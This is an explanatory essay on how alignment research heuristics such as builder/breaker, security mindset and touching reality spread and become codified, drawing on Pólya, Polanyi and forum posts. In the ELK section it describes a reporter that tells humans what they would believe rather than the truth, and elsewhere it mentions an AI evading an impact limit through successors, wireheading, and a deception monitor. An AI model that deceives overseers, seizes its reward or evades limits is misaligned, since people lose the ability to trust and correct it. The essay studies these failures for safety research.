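# How informal research heuristics spread and become codified in the alignment community

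## What is a research heuristic, and why does alignment research rely on them?

A research heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing or approaching a research problem that is often useful but not guaranteed to work. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including ones more capable than any that exist today, act as their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers share a set of heuristics, many of which they learned from one another rather than from textbooks. One is to write down a proposed safety method and then have somebody else look for a case in which it fails. Another is to run a small, crude experiment before planning a large one.

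Some of these rules have fixed labels, such as "builder/breaker" for the propose-and-attack habit. A named heuristic is a research heuristic with such a label, which lets people teach, cite and request it. Alignment researchers pass named heuristics on through forum posts, mentorship programmes and reference guides, and some of these heuristics have since become selection criteria, scoring rubrics and instructions for AI systems.

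### Heuristics, theorems, tests and norms

The adjective "heuristic" means "serving to discover", as the mathematician George Pólya (1945) explained in *How to Solve It*, which brought the word back into use among mathematicians. Clement (2022) applies the idea to science in *Multiple Levels of Heuristic Reasoning Processes in Scientific Model Construction*, examining 24 strategies taken from the history of genetics, the history of electromagnetism and recordings of experts thinking aloud over mechanics problems. Clement calls them all heuristic because none is sure to work.

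A theorem is different, and one of Pólya's examples shows where the difference lies. Add the first four cubes, 1 + 8 + 27 + 64, and the total is 100, which is 10². The sums of the first one, two, three, four and five cubes are the squares of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. Those numbers rise by 2, 3, 4 and 5, which suggests a general law:

1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = (1 + 2 + … + n)²

So far this is a guess supported by five cases. We can prove it by writing the right-hand side as [n(n+1)/2]² and working out how much it grows when n rises by one. It grows by exactly (n+1)³, the next cube, so if the law holds for one number, it holds for the next. Since it holds for 1, it holds for every positive whole number. We found the law using the heuristic "try small cases and look for a pattern", but this didn't prove it, and plenty of patterns in small cases break down later. Pólya accepted this kind of provisional reasoning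 but objected to people presenting it as proof.

A heuristic also differs from a method with known error rates. Pólya recalls that Columbus's crew took birds as a sign of land and were disappointed several times before they were right. Suppose sailors had logged many voyages and seen birds on 80% of days near land but only 20% of days on the open sea. Each sighting would then multiply the odds of nearby land by four, and a captain could work out how far to trust it. Columbus had no such counts, and neither does a researcher who follows the advice to start with the simplest version of a problem, because nobody has tallied how often it saves or wastes time.

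Heuristics also differ from norms of conduct. Researchers can drop a heuristic when it stops helping, but they should report failed experiments and credit their colleagues even when doing so brings them no closer to a result. The same advice can be both a heuristic and a norm. Researchers might follow "Try to break your own proposal before you publish it" because it catches errors early, which makes it a heuristic, or because they owe readers the effort, which makes it a norm. A study showing that the practice catches few errors would weaken the first reason but not the second.

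### Pólya's list

*How to Solve It* is the best-known attempt to write research heuristics down. Its core is a short list of questions, which the 1957 edition arranges in four phases: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry out the plan, and look back at the solution. The first phase includes "What is the unknown?" and "What are the data?". The second includes "Do you know a related problem?" and the suggestion to keep only part of the condition and drop the rest.

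One of Pólya's puzzles shows how to use the list. You are at a river with two unmarked pails, a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail. How do you bring back exactly six quarts?

Pólya recommends starting from the unknown and working backwards, whereas most people start pouring. They fill the nine-quart pail, empty what they can into the four-quart one, find themselves with five quarts, and try something else. Working backwards, you start with the goal of six quarts in the large pail. You could get there by pouring exactly three quarts out of a full large pail, which is possible if the small pail already holds one quart and has room for only three more. You can get that one quart by filling the large pail and pouring out four quarts twice.

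The solver then reverses the order. She fills the large pail, then twice fills the small pail from it and empties the small pail into the river. She pours the remaining quart into the small pail, refills the large pail, and tops up the small one from it, which leaves six quarts in the large pail.

Looking back, the last of Pólya's phases, means checking the result and asking what else the method can be used for. When students find that the diagonal of a box with sides a, b and c is √(a² + b² + c²), he has them check that swapping the letters leaves the formula unchanged, and that setting c to zero gives the diagonal of a rectangle. A wrong formula is less likely to pass several such checks than just one.

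Even with the advice to work backwards, somebody still had to see that one quart in the small pail was the key to the puzzle, a step that Pólya concedes is "not easy at all". DundeeMath's *Heuristics*, a set of university course notes, makes the general point that each named heuristic is a label for a family of related devices, too imprecise to apply as it stands. The solver must first pick the right one and then turn it into something that can be carried out.

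Choosing a heuristic is hard because good heuristics can contradict each other. In a 1990 foreword to Pólya's book, the mathematician Ian Stewart cites "leave the hard bit to last" as a useful principle among research mathematicians, then says it is equally valid to go straight for the hard bit. Stewart counts this as a strength, since a stuck solver has something else to try. But it also makes a list of heuristics very hard to refute, because the list includes whichever order succeeds.

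Stewart also points out that some heuristics work only in the setting they came from. "Did you use all the data?" is a good question for a student because teachers rarely include unnecessary facts in the problems they write. In research, the researcher invents the problem, much of the available information is irrelevant, and there may be no answer.

### Tacit knowledge and codification

Pólya thought his questions were plain common sense, and that people who approach a problem sensibly often cannot say what they are doing. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, built a theory of knowledge on that observation. For example, we can recognize a familiar face among a thousand without being able to explain how. Know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge.

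Polanyi thought the written rules of an art could be useful, but only to people who can fit them into practical knowledge they already have. He calls these rules "maxims" in a passage from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), reproduced in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), and says they cannot replace that knowledge. This is why the same advice can seem exactly right to an experienced researcher and empty to a beginner.

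Polanyi thought people acquire the rest through apprenticeship. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes him as saying that an apprentice who watches and copies a master unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including rules the master does not know. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes more of the passage, including the line "To learn by example is to submit to authority." The apprentice has to copy first and trust that there is a reason for what the master does. An apprentice who does this will also copy the master's superstitions, and cannot tell them from the skill while copying.

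Research taste, the ability to judge in advance which research directions will be productive, is the form of tacit knowledge that matters most here. *Research Taste*, an Alignment Forum topic page by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". Many people have strong intuitions about what to work on, but under this definition only those whose intuitions lead to productive research have taste, so nobody can properly confirm a person's taste until the results are known.

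Codification means turning an informal habit into written guidance, an exercise, a rubric or a rule. *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides the process into building a model, creating a language and writing messages. Builder/breaker fits this scheme well enough. Someone first has to notice that good theoretical work often alternates between proposing ideas and attacking them, which is a model of the habit. The two roles then need names. Only after that can anyone write the post or exercise that teaches the method to strangers.

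Writing a heuristic down helps it spread, because text is easy to copy and a newcomer can learn the heuristic without knowing anybody who practises it. Readers can also point to the exact sentence they think is wrong, which they can't do with an unspoken habit. Much tacit knowledge may be unwritten only because nobody has yet made the effort to write it down. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* discusses a framework that places codifiable knowledge between what nobody could articulate and what is already fully explicit.

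Once a rule is codified, people tend to lose the sense of when to apply it. Stewart remarks that guidelines fail if people take them too literally, and that they need interpreting through experience. How much of this judgment survives depends heavily on the form of codification. Readers can ignore an essay's advice when it does not fit. An assessor with a scoring rubric has less freedom, and an applicant who knows the rubric has less still. A habit that its first users followed when it seemed to help can become something everyone must display.

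### Why alignment researchers lean on heuristics

Clement asks how scientists arrive at successful theories using heuristics that often fail individually. They do so largely by testing what the heuristics produce. In Clement's three cases, scientists repeatedly generate a model, evaluate it and modify it. The history of genetics shows how severe the evaluation can be. Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance predicted that certain crosses would give four types of offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Breeders then found linked traits with other ratios. William Bateson patched the theory by supposing that some germ cells multiply more than others. Thomas Hunt Morgan objected that nobody had ever seen this happen and that further odd ratios would need further patches. He proposed instead that genes sit on chromosomes like beads on a string. His model implied that chromosomes break and rejoin, which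 observers later confirmed, and the evidence ruled out Bateson's reasonable hunch.

In some fields, researchers can test a hunch in days. A biochemist who suspects that a compound blocks an enzyme can mix the two and find out by the end of the week. After a few hundred such weeks, a biochemist with bad hunches has either improved them or noticed that they are bad.

Many of the central questions in alignment cannot be tested in a week. One is whether a training method that keeps today's models honest will also work on a system that understands its overseers better than they understand it. A researcher has to decide now whether to spend two years on that question, but the system that would settle it does not exist yet. Even when it does, the answer may be hard to read, since a system that conceals a fault well looks much like one that has no fault. Some mistaken heuristics are also never corrected,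 because once they persuade people to abandon a line of work, nobody finds out what that work would have produced.

Mathematicians also choose problems years before they know whether the choice was good, but they can use proof to check each result along the way. A proof settles less in alignment theory, because much depends on whether its assumptions will describe the systems people eventually build.

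Alignment researchers rely most on heuristics when choosing problems and doing theoretical work, because the results that would correct those heuristics are slowest to arrive there. Experiments can give faster feedback. A researcher can train a small model to hide some behaviour, try out a method for detecting it, and have a result within days. That result can correct habits about how to run experiments, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the experiment was the right one to run, or whether the method would catch a more capable model that had learned concealment by itself.

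### The forums and MATS

LessWrong is a public discussion site, opened in 2009, where people write about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Anyone can join, and readers vote posts up or down.

The Alignment Forum is LessWrong's companion site for alignment research. It has stricter limits on who may post, and its content also appears on LessWrong. Its page on research taste lists eight posts, five with titles that describe them as one person's or one team's practice, including Paul Christiano's "My research methodology" and "How I select alignment research projects" by Ethan Perez and two colleagues.

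MATS is a mentorship programme that places new researchers with experienced alignment researchers for about three months. It calls its participants fellows, but called them scholars in earlier documents. Each mentor or mentoring team runs a "stream" with its own research area and chooses its own fellows, so MATS is closer than the forums to apprenticeship as Polanyi described it.

### Popularity, endorsement and effect

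People can easily confuse the claims that a heuristic is popular, that experts endorse it, and that it improves research, but each needs its own evidence.

Popularity is the easiest to measure. On the Alignment Forum, Perez's "Tips for Empirical Alignment Research" has a score of 88 and Christiano's post has a score of 72. These scores measure readers' approval, which may partly reflect clear writing or a well-known author. They do not show whether any readers changed how they work.

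Endorsement means that people with a record of good research recommend the heuristic. This is better evidence, though weaker than it looks. Successful researchers remember the habits that came before their successes, and those who followed the same habits without success rarely write the guide. If Polanyi was right, experts may also be mistaken about which rules they follow. Stewart calls working mathematicians' anecdotal support for Pólya's strategies "massive and convincing", but treats whether people can learn to solve problems by using them as a separate question, which education researchers have had to test.

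To show that a heuristic improves research, somebody would have to compare the work of people who use it with the work of similar people who don't, ideally after assigning the heuristic at random. The measure of good work would also have to be independent of the heuristic, which is the difficult part in alignment. Suppose mentors believe in builder/breaker, teach it to their fellows, and then score the fellows partly on how well they attack their own proposals. The fellows who learned the method will score higher whether or not it leads to better research, so their higher scores will reflect the mentors' endorsement of the method rather than provide separate evidence that it works.

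## Which heuristics are taught for theoretical work, and how are they used?

Alignment theorists try to devise, on paper, training methods that would keep a very capable AI system honest and under human control. They can't test these methods on such a system, so most of the heuristics they teach one another are ways to find mistakes without such tests.

### Builder/breaker

Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described his own work in *My research methodology* (2021) as alternating between two tasks. He thinks of a plausible algorithm for aligning an AI system, and then of a plausible story in which that algorithm fails. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the two tasks to separate roles, a builder and a breaker, though one person can play both. A round goes like this:

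1. The builder proposes a way of training the system.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a hypothetical situation in which the proposal might fail.
3. The builder describes what the system should learn to do in that situation.
4. The breaker describes something bad that the system could learn instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible, and can ask for more detail in the hope of finding a contradiction.

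If the builder wins that argument, the breaker looks for another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new proposal. The researchers hope to finish with a proposal that nobody can break, which is then ready for experiments. Failing that, they hope to find a test case that defeats every proposal they can think of, which would suggest that the problem has no solution.

The breaker can rule out a proposal with one plausible story of how it fails, without showing that the failure is likely. Christiano counts a story as plausible if it contradicts nothing he knows about the world. He adopts this strict standard partly because he fears a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, leaving no time to invent another. The standard is also convenient, because thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than predicting what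 it will do in practice. Christiano and colleagues say they can check many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

Asking for detail sometimes saves a proposal by showing that a story about its failure is impossible. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom and never forms any explicit concept of the things people care about. When he filled in the details, he found that this couldn't happen, because the AI's computer is part of the world and cannot run a detailed simulation that includes itself. He then changed the story so that the AI used a simpler but unfamiliar model of the world, and the original difficulty came back.

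### The diamond in the vault

The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many controls, which are too complicated for the owner to operate. The system's predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

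The camera can show a safe diamond when the diamond is gone, because some action sequences swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though it isn't visible on screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The problem is how to train the reporter to answer truthfully.

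The builder starts by training the reporter on easy cases. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is obvious, and people label each video with the right answer. The builder hopes the reporter will still answer correctly when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

As a test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, and it lets you calculate the probability of each value given what you have observed. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net has a single variable for where the diamond is. The builder wants a "direct translator", a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the person's by checking the points until it finds the diamond. The breaker instead proposes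 a "human simulator", a reporter that works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and answers with that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after hidden tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

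The training data include only cases like the first two, where both reporters are always right, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator. If people mislabel a few videos, the data favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

The builder next proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the same wrong answer, and training will correct it.

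The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator, which checks all hundred weaknesses before answering. It passes training because its list includes every trick a human operator could invent, but it fails when the AI finds a trick outside the list, such as corrupting the camera's memory using physics no human understands.

So the builder tries to lengthen the list. AI assistants do research and explain it to the operator, who can then think of ways to tamper that no unaided person would have found. Christiano and colleagues let the builder assume that the assistants are honest and competent. The breaker objects that the predictor learned through gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and that learning this way may take far fewer resources than research that people can follow. For instance, a model that predicts how proteins fold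 may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The builder wants a solution that adds little to the resources needed for training, so the assistants may reach that limit before they have taught people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates these better-educated people passes training and then fails on whatever they weren't taught.

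The builder can also have people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People could then use it to predict videos but not to label them.

The builder then gives up on better data and tries to make the bad reporter harder to learn. One way is to penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so past some point the penalty favours the simulator.

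In another proposal, the builder penalises reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a fake picture in front of the camera, the predictor may represent the theft well before it has finished the video. The direct translator can answer at that stage, but the human simulator has to wait for the video. The breaker then imagines a thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether it is. A reporter that answers "safe" at this point can do so earlier than the honest one can answer.

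Every proposal had a counterexample, though Christiano and colleagues thought some of these were shaky, especially those against limiting the reporter's computation. They had first believed that the hard part was finding any training objective that favored the direct translator, but by the end they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty at all. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a guide that grew out of conversations with Christiano, calls these proposals "potshots", meaning quick attempts that had some chance of working and from which the researchers learned where the obstacles were.

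The human simulator is an example of the error that builder/breaker can catch. A researcher who tested the first proposal on videos that people can label might see a perfect score and conclude that the reporter was honest. Collecting ten times as many such videos would only make the researcher more confident.

But the breaker has shown only that the argument for the proposal does not rule out a human simulator, not that real training would produce one. The method misleads people who treat a counterexample as a forecast. It also depends on someone's judgment about which stories are plausible. Christiano concedes that nobody can fully specify a story about the world, whereas a computer scientist who claims that an algorithm is slow on a certain network can write down every point and connection in that network.

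### Security mindset

The breaker's way of thinking is familiar in computer security. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls the habit of noticing how things could go wrong the "security mindset". His example is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. A friend was surprised that anyone would post ants, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address he wrote on the card.

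*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation. It distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from the deeper and rarer skill of examining your own argument for why the system is safe and removing assumptions from it.

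Yudkowsky gives the example of a password file. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an attacker will read the file, so she encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. She could also encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven, but the extra keys add little security, because an attacker who can read the first two can probably read the whole disk.

A programmer with the deeper skill doesn't rely on the password file staying secret. She stores only a "hash" of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords. She still protects the file in case the hash function has a flaw.

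Yudkowsky suggests learning this by writing down the story that explains why the system is safe, then rewriting it until it contains only neutral facts, with no words such as "enough" or "too hard" that assume the conclusion. For example, "Nobody can guess the password" becomes "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" and "no attacker can make more than a trillion attempts". The second claim then becomes three more: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, an attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections.

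You can check statements like these. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 300,000 connections can make nearly 800 billion attempts, which is indeed under a trillion. Fifty bits of entropy means about a million billion equally likely passwords, so a trillion attempts would succeed about one time in a thousand. If that's too often, you can see which numbers to change.

The dialogue also gives the reason for applying this to AI. Suppose a program accepts a kilobyte of input, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. Random inputs will never hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. The danger comes from searching for the rare cases, and a powerful AI system that searches through plans could do this without anybody intending an attack. Yudkowsky once discussed a scheme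 to stop an AI from improving itself too far overnight, and the other person doubted that it could improve that quickly. Yudkowsky answered that the design should not depend on whether it could. The system should halt after a fixed amount of improvement, however quickly it gets there, and wait for a programmer.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, connects the two heuristics in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. On his account, the builder is writing the kind of safety argument Yudkowsky wants, with sound steps and assumptions that are explicit, plausible and few. The number matters because each added assumption is another way for the argument to fail. If five independent assumptions are each 90% likely, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. The breaker can attack an assumption, or accept all of them and describe a case in which the conclusion is still false.

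Demski prefers to see this as a cooperative game in which the breaker looks for the objection that rules out the most proposals at once. A fussy technical objection is good news for the builder, because it suggests that the breaker could find nothing worse. He also warns against reading the breaker's objections as predictions. Alignment researchers often say that an AI trained on rewards might seize control of the reward signal, which they call wireheading. Newcomers think this is a prediction, but Demski's point is that the rewards cannot rule it out. If a plan relied on the AI wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

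The security mindset has no rule for when to stop worrying. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a page from a security course that assigns Yudkowsky's dialogue, warns that the mindset can turn into a paranoia "that sees the strangest risks in every situation". The course pairs the mindset with threat modelling, which starts from what you are protecting and who might attack it. Security engineers can also check their worries against a long record of real break-ins, while alignment theorists have no such record for systems more capable than today's.

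It isn't clear that anyone can teach the deeper skill either. Yudkowsky introduces his exercise as "screwy" advice that probably won't work, and when his fictional expert is asked whether it trains the skill, the expert makes a wild guess that it might. Polanyi had a similar view of maxims. He thought they mainly help people who already have most of the skill.

### The game tree of alignment

In the game tree of alignment, a group writes down many lines of proposals together, whereas builder/breaker usually follows one at a time. People list strategies for aligning AI, the ways each could fail, possible repairs, the ways the repairs could fail, and so on, like a chess player mapping moves and replies. When the tree gets too big, they look for problems that appear on many branches and merge them. John Wentworth used the exercise to train new researchers at MATS in 2022.

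An undated worked example, *Alignment Game Tree*, includes a proposal to limit an AI's impact by giving it only five minutes and few resources. The breaker points out that the AI could hand the job to another five-minute AI, which could do the same. The builder might ban successors, but would then need a rigorous definition of a successor. The builder might instead make the AI value finishing within five minutes, so that delegating scores badly. The breaker answers that defining this value could be as hard as the original problem.

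The exercise is meant to stop people from spending years on one part of a plan before noticing that the rest doesn't work. Demski recommends something similar for the same reason. He says alignment has a list of established subproblems but no specific plan that fits them all together, so a researcher who picks one from the list can't be confident that solving it will help. Wentworth makes the stronger claim that the exercise leads people to the most important subproblems, and that claim needs its own evidence.

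The most obvious drawback is that the tree gets messy. About fifteen people built the 2022 tree as one huge nested list, and many of them complained that it was unmanageable. A more serious problem is that some objections are too general. Several branches of the worked example stop at a question such as how anyone would know that the AI had learned the right values. That's reasonable to ask about almost any plan, but it doesn't describe a particular failure, which a counterexample in the vault problem must do. A group that counts how often an objection comes up may only be measuring how easily it comes to mind.

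### Prototypical examples

Game trees fill up with phrases such as "bounded agent" and "human values", which people can argue about for a long time while picturing different things. To remedy this, researchers teach people to demand a prototypical example, meaning a specific and typical case of whatever they are discussing.

Wentworth's trainees worked in pairs to practise giving concrete examples. One read the summary of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field, stopping after every sentence to give a concrete example of what it might mean. The other complained that the example was too vague, which in Wentworth's experience almost nobody does enough.

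In theoretical work, an everyday example may not be precise enough. *How to do theoretical research* contrasts "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs" with a set of random 1,000-bit strings, generated by an exactly stated rule, in which a string counts as a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1. The second example is much less realistic, but you can calculate with it.

The same guide shrinks the vault problem to a few logical symbols. Let *d* mean that the diamond is present. There are two cameras, and *h₁* and *h₂* mean that somebody has hacked the first or the second. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if somebody has hacked that camera:

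*x* = *d* or *h₁*

*y* = *d* or *h₂*

A good reporter answers with *d*, while a bad one answers "*x* and *y*", meaning that both cameras show a diamond. The bad reporter goes wrong when somebody hacks both cameras. Suppose that a single hack, *h*, always affects both. Each camera then shows "*d* or *h*", and swapping *d* and *h* changes nothing, so no method that uses only these formulas could tell a diamond from a hack. The researcher can then work on whether the problem is impossible or the example leaves out something that real vaults have.

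An example misleads when people mistake its peculiarities for general features. The guide quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's account of how major problems get solved, in which people make this mistake repeatedly. Somebody solves a simple case, extends the method to a few more, and eventually realises that the method relied on a property those cases happened to share. Then somebody finds cases that lack the property.

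Insisting on concrete results can also shut out slower kinds of work. The guide says theorists should be able to point to new examples or algorithms every few days or weeks. One reader objected that this advice would have kept Darwin off the *Beagle*. After Darwin realised that species change, he spent about a year and a half trying to work out why, and for much of that time he had little to show beyond a good question. The guide says it describes one way of doing one kind of research, but the reader worried that people forget such a caveat by the end of a long list of tips.

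### Unlimited computing power

Another way to simplify a problem is to ignore the limits of real computers and ask what program would solve it on a computer of any size. If nobody can answer, faster machines alone would not solve the problem.

*Unbounded analysis*, an Alignment Forum page, gives the standard illustration, which is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay arguing, correctly, that a supposed chess-playing machine had a person hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. The search is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could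 finish it. Shannon still understood what a chess program has to do, which Poe had not, although it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

According to *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI's rule for choosing problems was to look for ones its researchers still couldn't solve if the challenge were much simpler, for example if they had a great deal of computing power and the AI had very simple goals.

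The heuristic helps researchers avoid mistaking a name for a solution. Someone could write a formal paper about a chess program that always picks the move with the highest "ideal goodness", give this quantity a Greek letter, and never say how to compute it. If they tried to write the program, even for an imaginary computer, they would immediately notice that the method for computing it was missing.

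The same page lists ways the heuristic can go wrong. Nobody can run the resulting program, so some mistakes will escape notice. A theorist can also simplify away the thing that was confusing. Suppose the question is how an AI could safely design its own successor. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly, but it would then have to be larger than the successor, so it could never build anything as capable as itself. Theorists can also hide the confusing part in an extra term of an equation and never explain how to calculate it. A warning sign in both cases is that the paper was too easy to write. The advice is to state exactly what the solution left out and require the next one to include it.

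A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* argued that assuming unlimited computing power can make a problem harder. An AI with enormous computing power would try to predict every branch of the far future, and people would then have to say what they want in each one. They might never face this difficulty with a system that has ordinary limits.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a related complaint about builder/breaker in a comment on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He said the method encourages people to condition repeatedly on speculative dangers, reasoning as if each were real, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose the breaker describes a danger that has a 20% chance of being real, and the builder replaces a simple proposal with a complicated one that avoids it. There is an 80% chance that the danger isn't real and the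 builder didn't need to avoid it, and the complicated proposal may have problems of its own. After several rounds, the builder's proposal could be poorly suited to the systems people actually build.

In Turner's example, which also involves a diamond, developers take a network that has already learned from large amounts of data, including examples to imitate, and reward it for approaching a diamond. The breaker can say that these rewards fit two lessons equally well, "go to diamonds" and "do whatever produces reward". Turner conjectured that the network would not begin with a detailed model of its own training, so the early rewards would strengthen its existing concept of a diamond. Once that concept produced the right behaviour, little error would remain to push training towards the other lesson.

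He accepted that he might be wrong about this. But it bothered him that people hear the breaker's objection and conclude that simple training by reward cannot work, instead of asking which training conditions lead to which lesson. Researchers can study that question now by locating the relevant concepts inside a network and watching how rewards change their influence. He saw no reason to choose a research direction as if an uncertainty were permanent when experiments can reduce it.

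Demski answered that the builder can make the same argument Turner had just made, and that a counterexample should lower a proposal's priority without ruling it out for good. Researchers should return to the proposal if the alternatives look worse. The builder can also reply with probabilities. If a plan needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, it will fail about once in a thousand times, which may be too often when failure would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore the chance of failure. If the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it. Demski suggested that Turner had found a flaw in how people apply the method, and asked why the method itself would have this bias.

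Turner largely agreed. He said he had not distinguished the ideal process from the way he believed people usually practise it, and that he was criticising the usual practice, as he imperfectly remembered it. He said the process would be productive if the breaker raised the reward problem, the builder gave reasons for thinking the risk is low, and the breaker then asked which training algorithm those reasons assume. He also confirmed that neglect of experiments had been most of his point.

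This did not fully settle the matter, because Demski was defending a less strict method than the one in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano and colleagues let the builder argue that a story is implausible, but they say that a strategy must not fail in a possible case "regardless of how likely that is". Under that rule, the builder in the coin example loses even with billions of coins. A newcomer who learns builder/breaker from their report will therefore learn the version most directly open to Turner's objection.

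Turner and Demski also disagreed about how much researchers can learn from today's experiments. Demski admitted to a bias against them, because he doesn't see how to extend results from current systems to much more capable ones with high confidence. He thought Turner's conjecture was reasonable for smaller networks, but that a large enough network might contain a part that already models the training process before it receives any reward, and training would then have to select against that part. Turner expected simpler features to dominate early and shape what the network learned later.

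Neither of them had counted how often people misuse the method. Someone could start by going through published exchanges and checking whether the builder responds to a counterexample with a probability or an experiment, or whether the proposal is never mentioned again.

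## Which heuristics are taught for experimental work, and how are they used?

Researchers who do experimental alignment work study existing AI systems, mostly the large language models behind chatbots. They can often find out within a day whether an idea works. Most of the heuristics they teach one another are meant to help them find out sooner and avoid fooling themselves when they interpret the results.

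### Touching reality

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, wrote *Touch reality as soon as possible* (2022) after talking to MATS fellows and other newcomers. The typical newcomer had read a few machine learning papers and more forum posts, and was trying to combine several recent ideas into one ambitious project. Chan describes these newcomers spending months on a detailed plan, then finding that its components work much worse than they expected.

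He advises them to test their ideas early, either with an experiment or, less often, by proving a new theorem. The test has to produce an answer that could show a belief was wrong, so writing code isn't enough.

In practice, this means picking a belief that the project depends on and building the smallest test of it. A researcher who plans to study debates between language models can first have people debate instead. Chan thought people would probably do at least as well as the models, so a debate format that failed with people was unlikely to work with models. That assumption was reasonable in 2022 but is much weaker now.

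Chan gives two examples of the mistake from his own work. He once spent a month on neural networks that process sentences as trees. He spent most of that time fixing software, and a few made-up tasks might have shown him sooner that the idea was poor. He and his colleagues then spent several months on Bayesian neural networks, which are supposed to estimate how uncertain their predictions are, because well-known professors had published impressive results with them. A few months later, an engineer found that many of these algorithms, including the one they had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions.

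The main drawback is that cleaning data is duller than discussing ideas, and Chan once put off a project's experiments for a month and a half to avoid it. Toy problems can also mislead. Scott Emmons commented that improvements to neural networks often work on toy problems and then fail on real ones, and Chan added a note to the post agreeing that toy results are not enough. A method is probably flawed if it fails on a toy problem it should solve easily, but it may still be useless even if it succeeds.

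### Which task to do first

Chan recommends Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* to anyone who wants to find a project's weak points quickly. The essay is also on the 2018 to 2025 reading list that MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, gives its students. Steinhardt considers projects in which every part has to succeed. He used to begin with the easy parts, which felt like progress, but then an obstacle in the hard part would ruin the whole plan and he would have to throw the easy work away.

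It is often better to start with the hardest part of a project, but "hard" can mean either likely to fail or slow to finish. Steinhardt's rule is to order tasks "from most informative per unit time to least informative per unit time". A task is informative here if it could show that the project will fail.

Suppose a researcher wants to build a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity and gives a warning when the model is being deceptive. The project has three tasks, with invented numbers:

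| Task | Days | Chance of success | Chance of failure ÷ days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and label 20,000 conversations | 10 | 90% | 1% |
| Write software fast enough for live use | 5 | 80% | 4% |
| Check that the activity differs when the model deceives | 2 | 50% | 25% |

Assume that the tasks are independent, that the researcher learns whether each has worked only at the end of it, and that she stops at the first failure. If she starts with the task most likely to succeed and works down the table, she always spends 10 days on the first task, has a 90% chance of going on to the second, and a 72% chance of reaching the third. The expected time is:

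10 + (0.9 × 5) + (0.9 × 0.8 × 2) = 15.9 days

In the opposite order, it is:

2 + (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 10) = 8.5 days

In either order, the project has a 36% chance of success and takes 17 days if it succeeds. The second order saves time only if the project fails.

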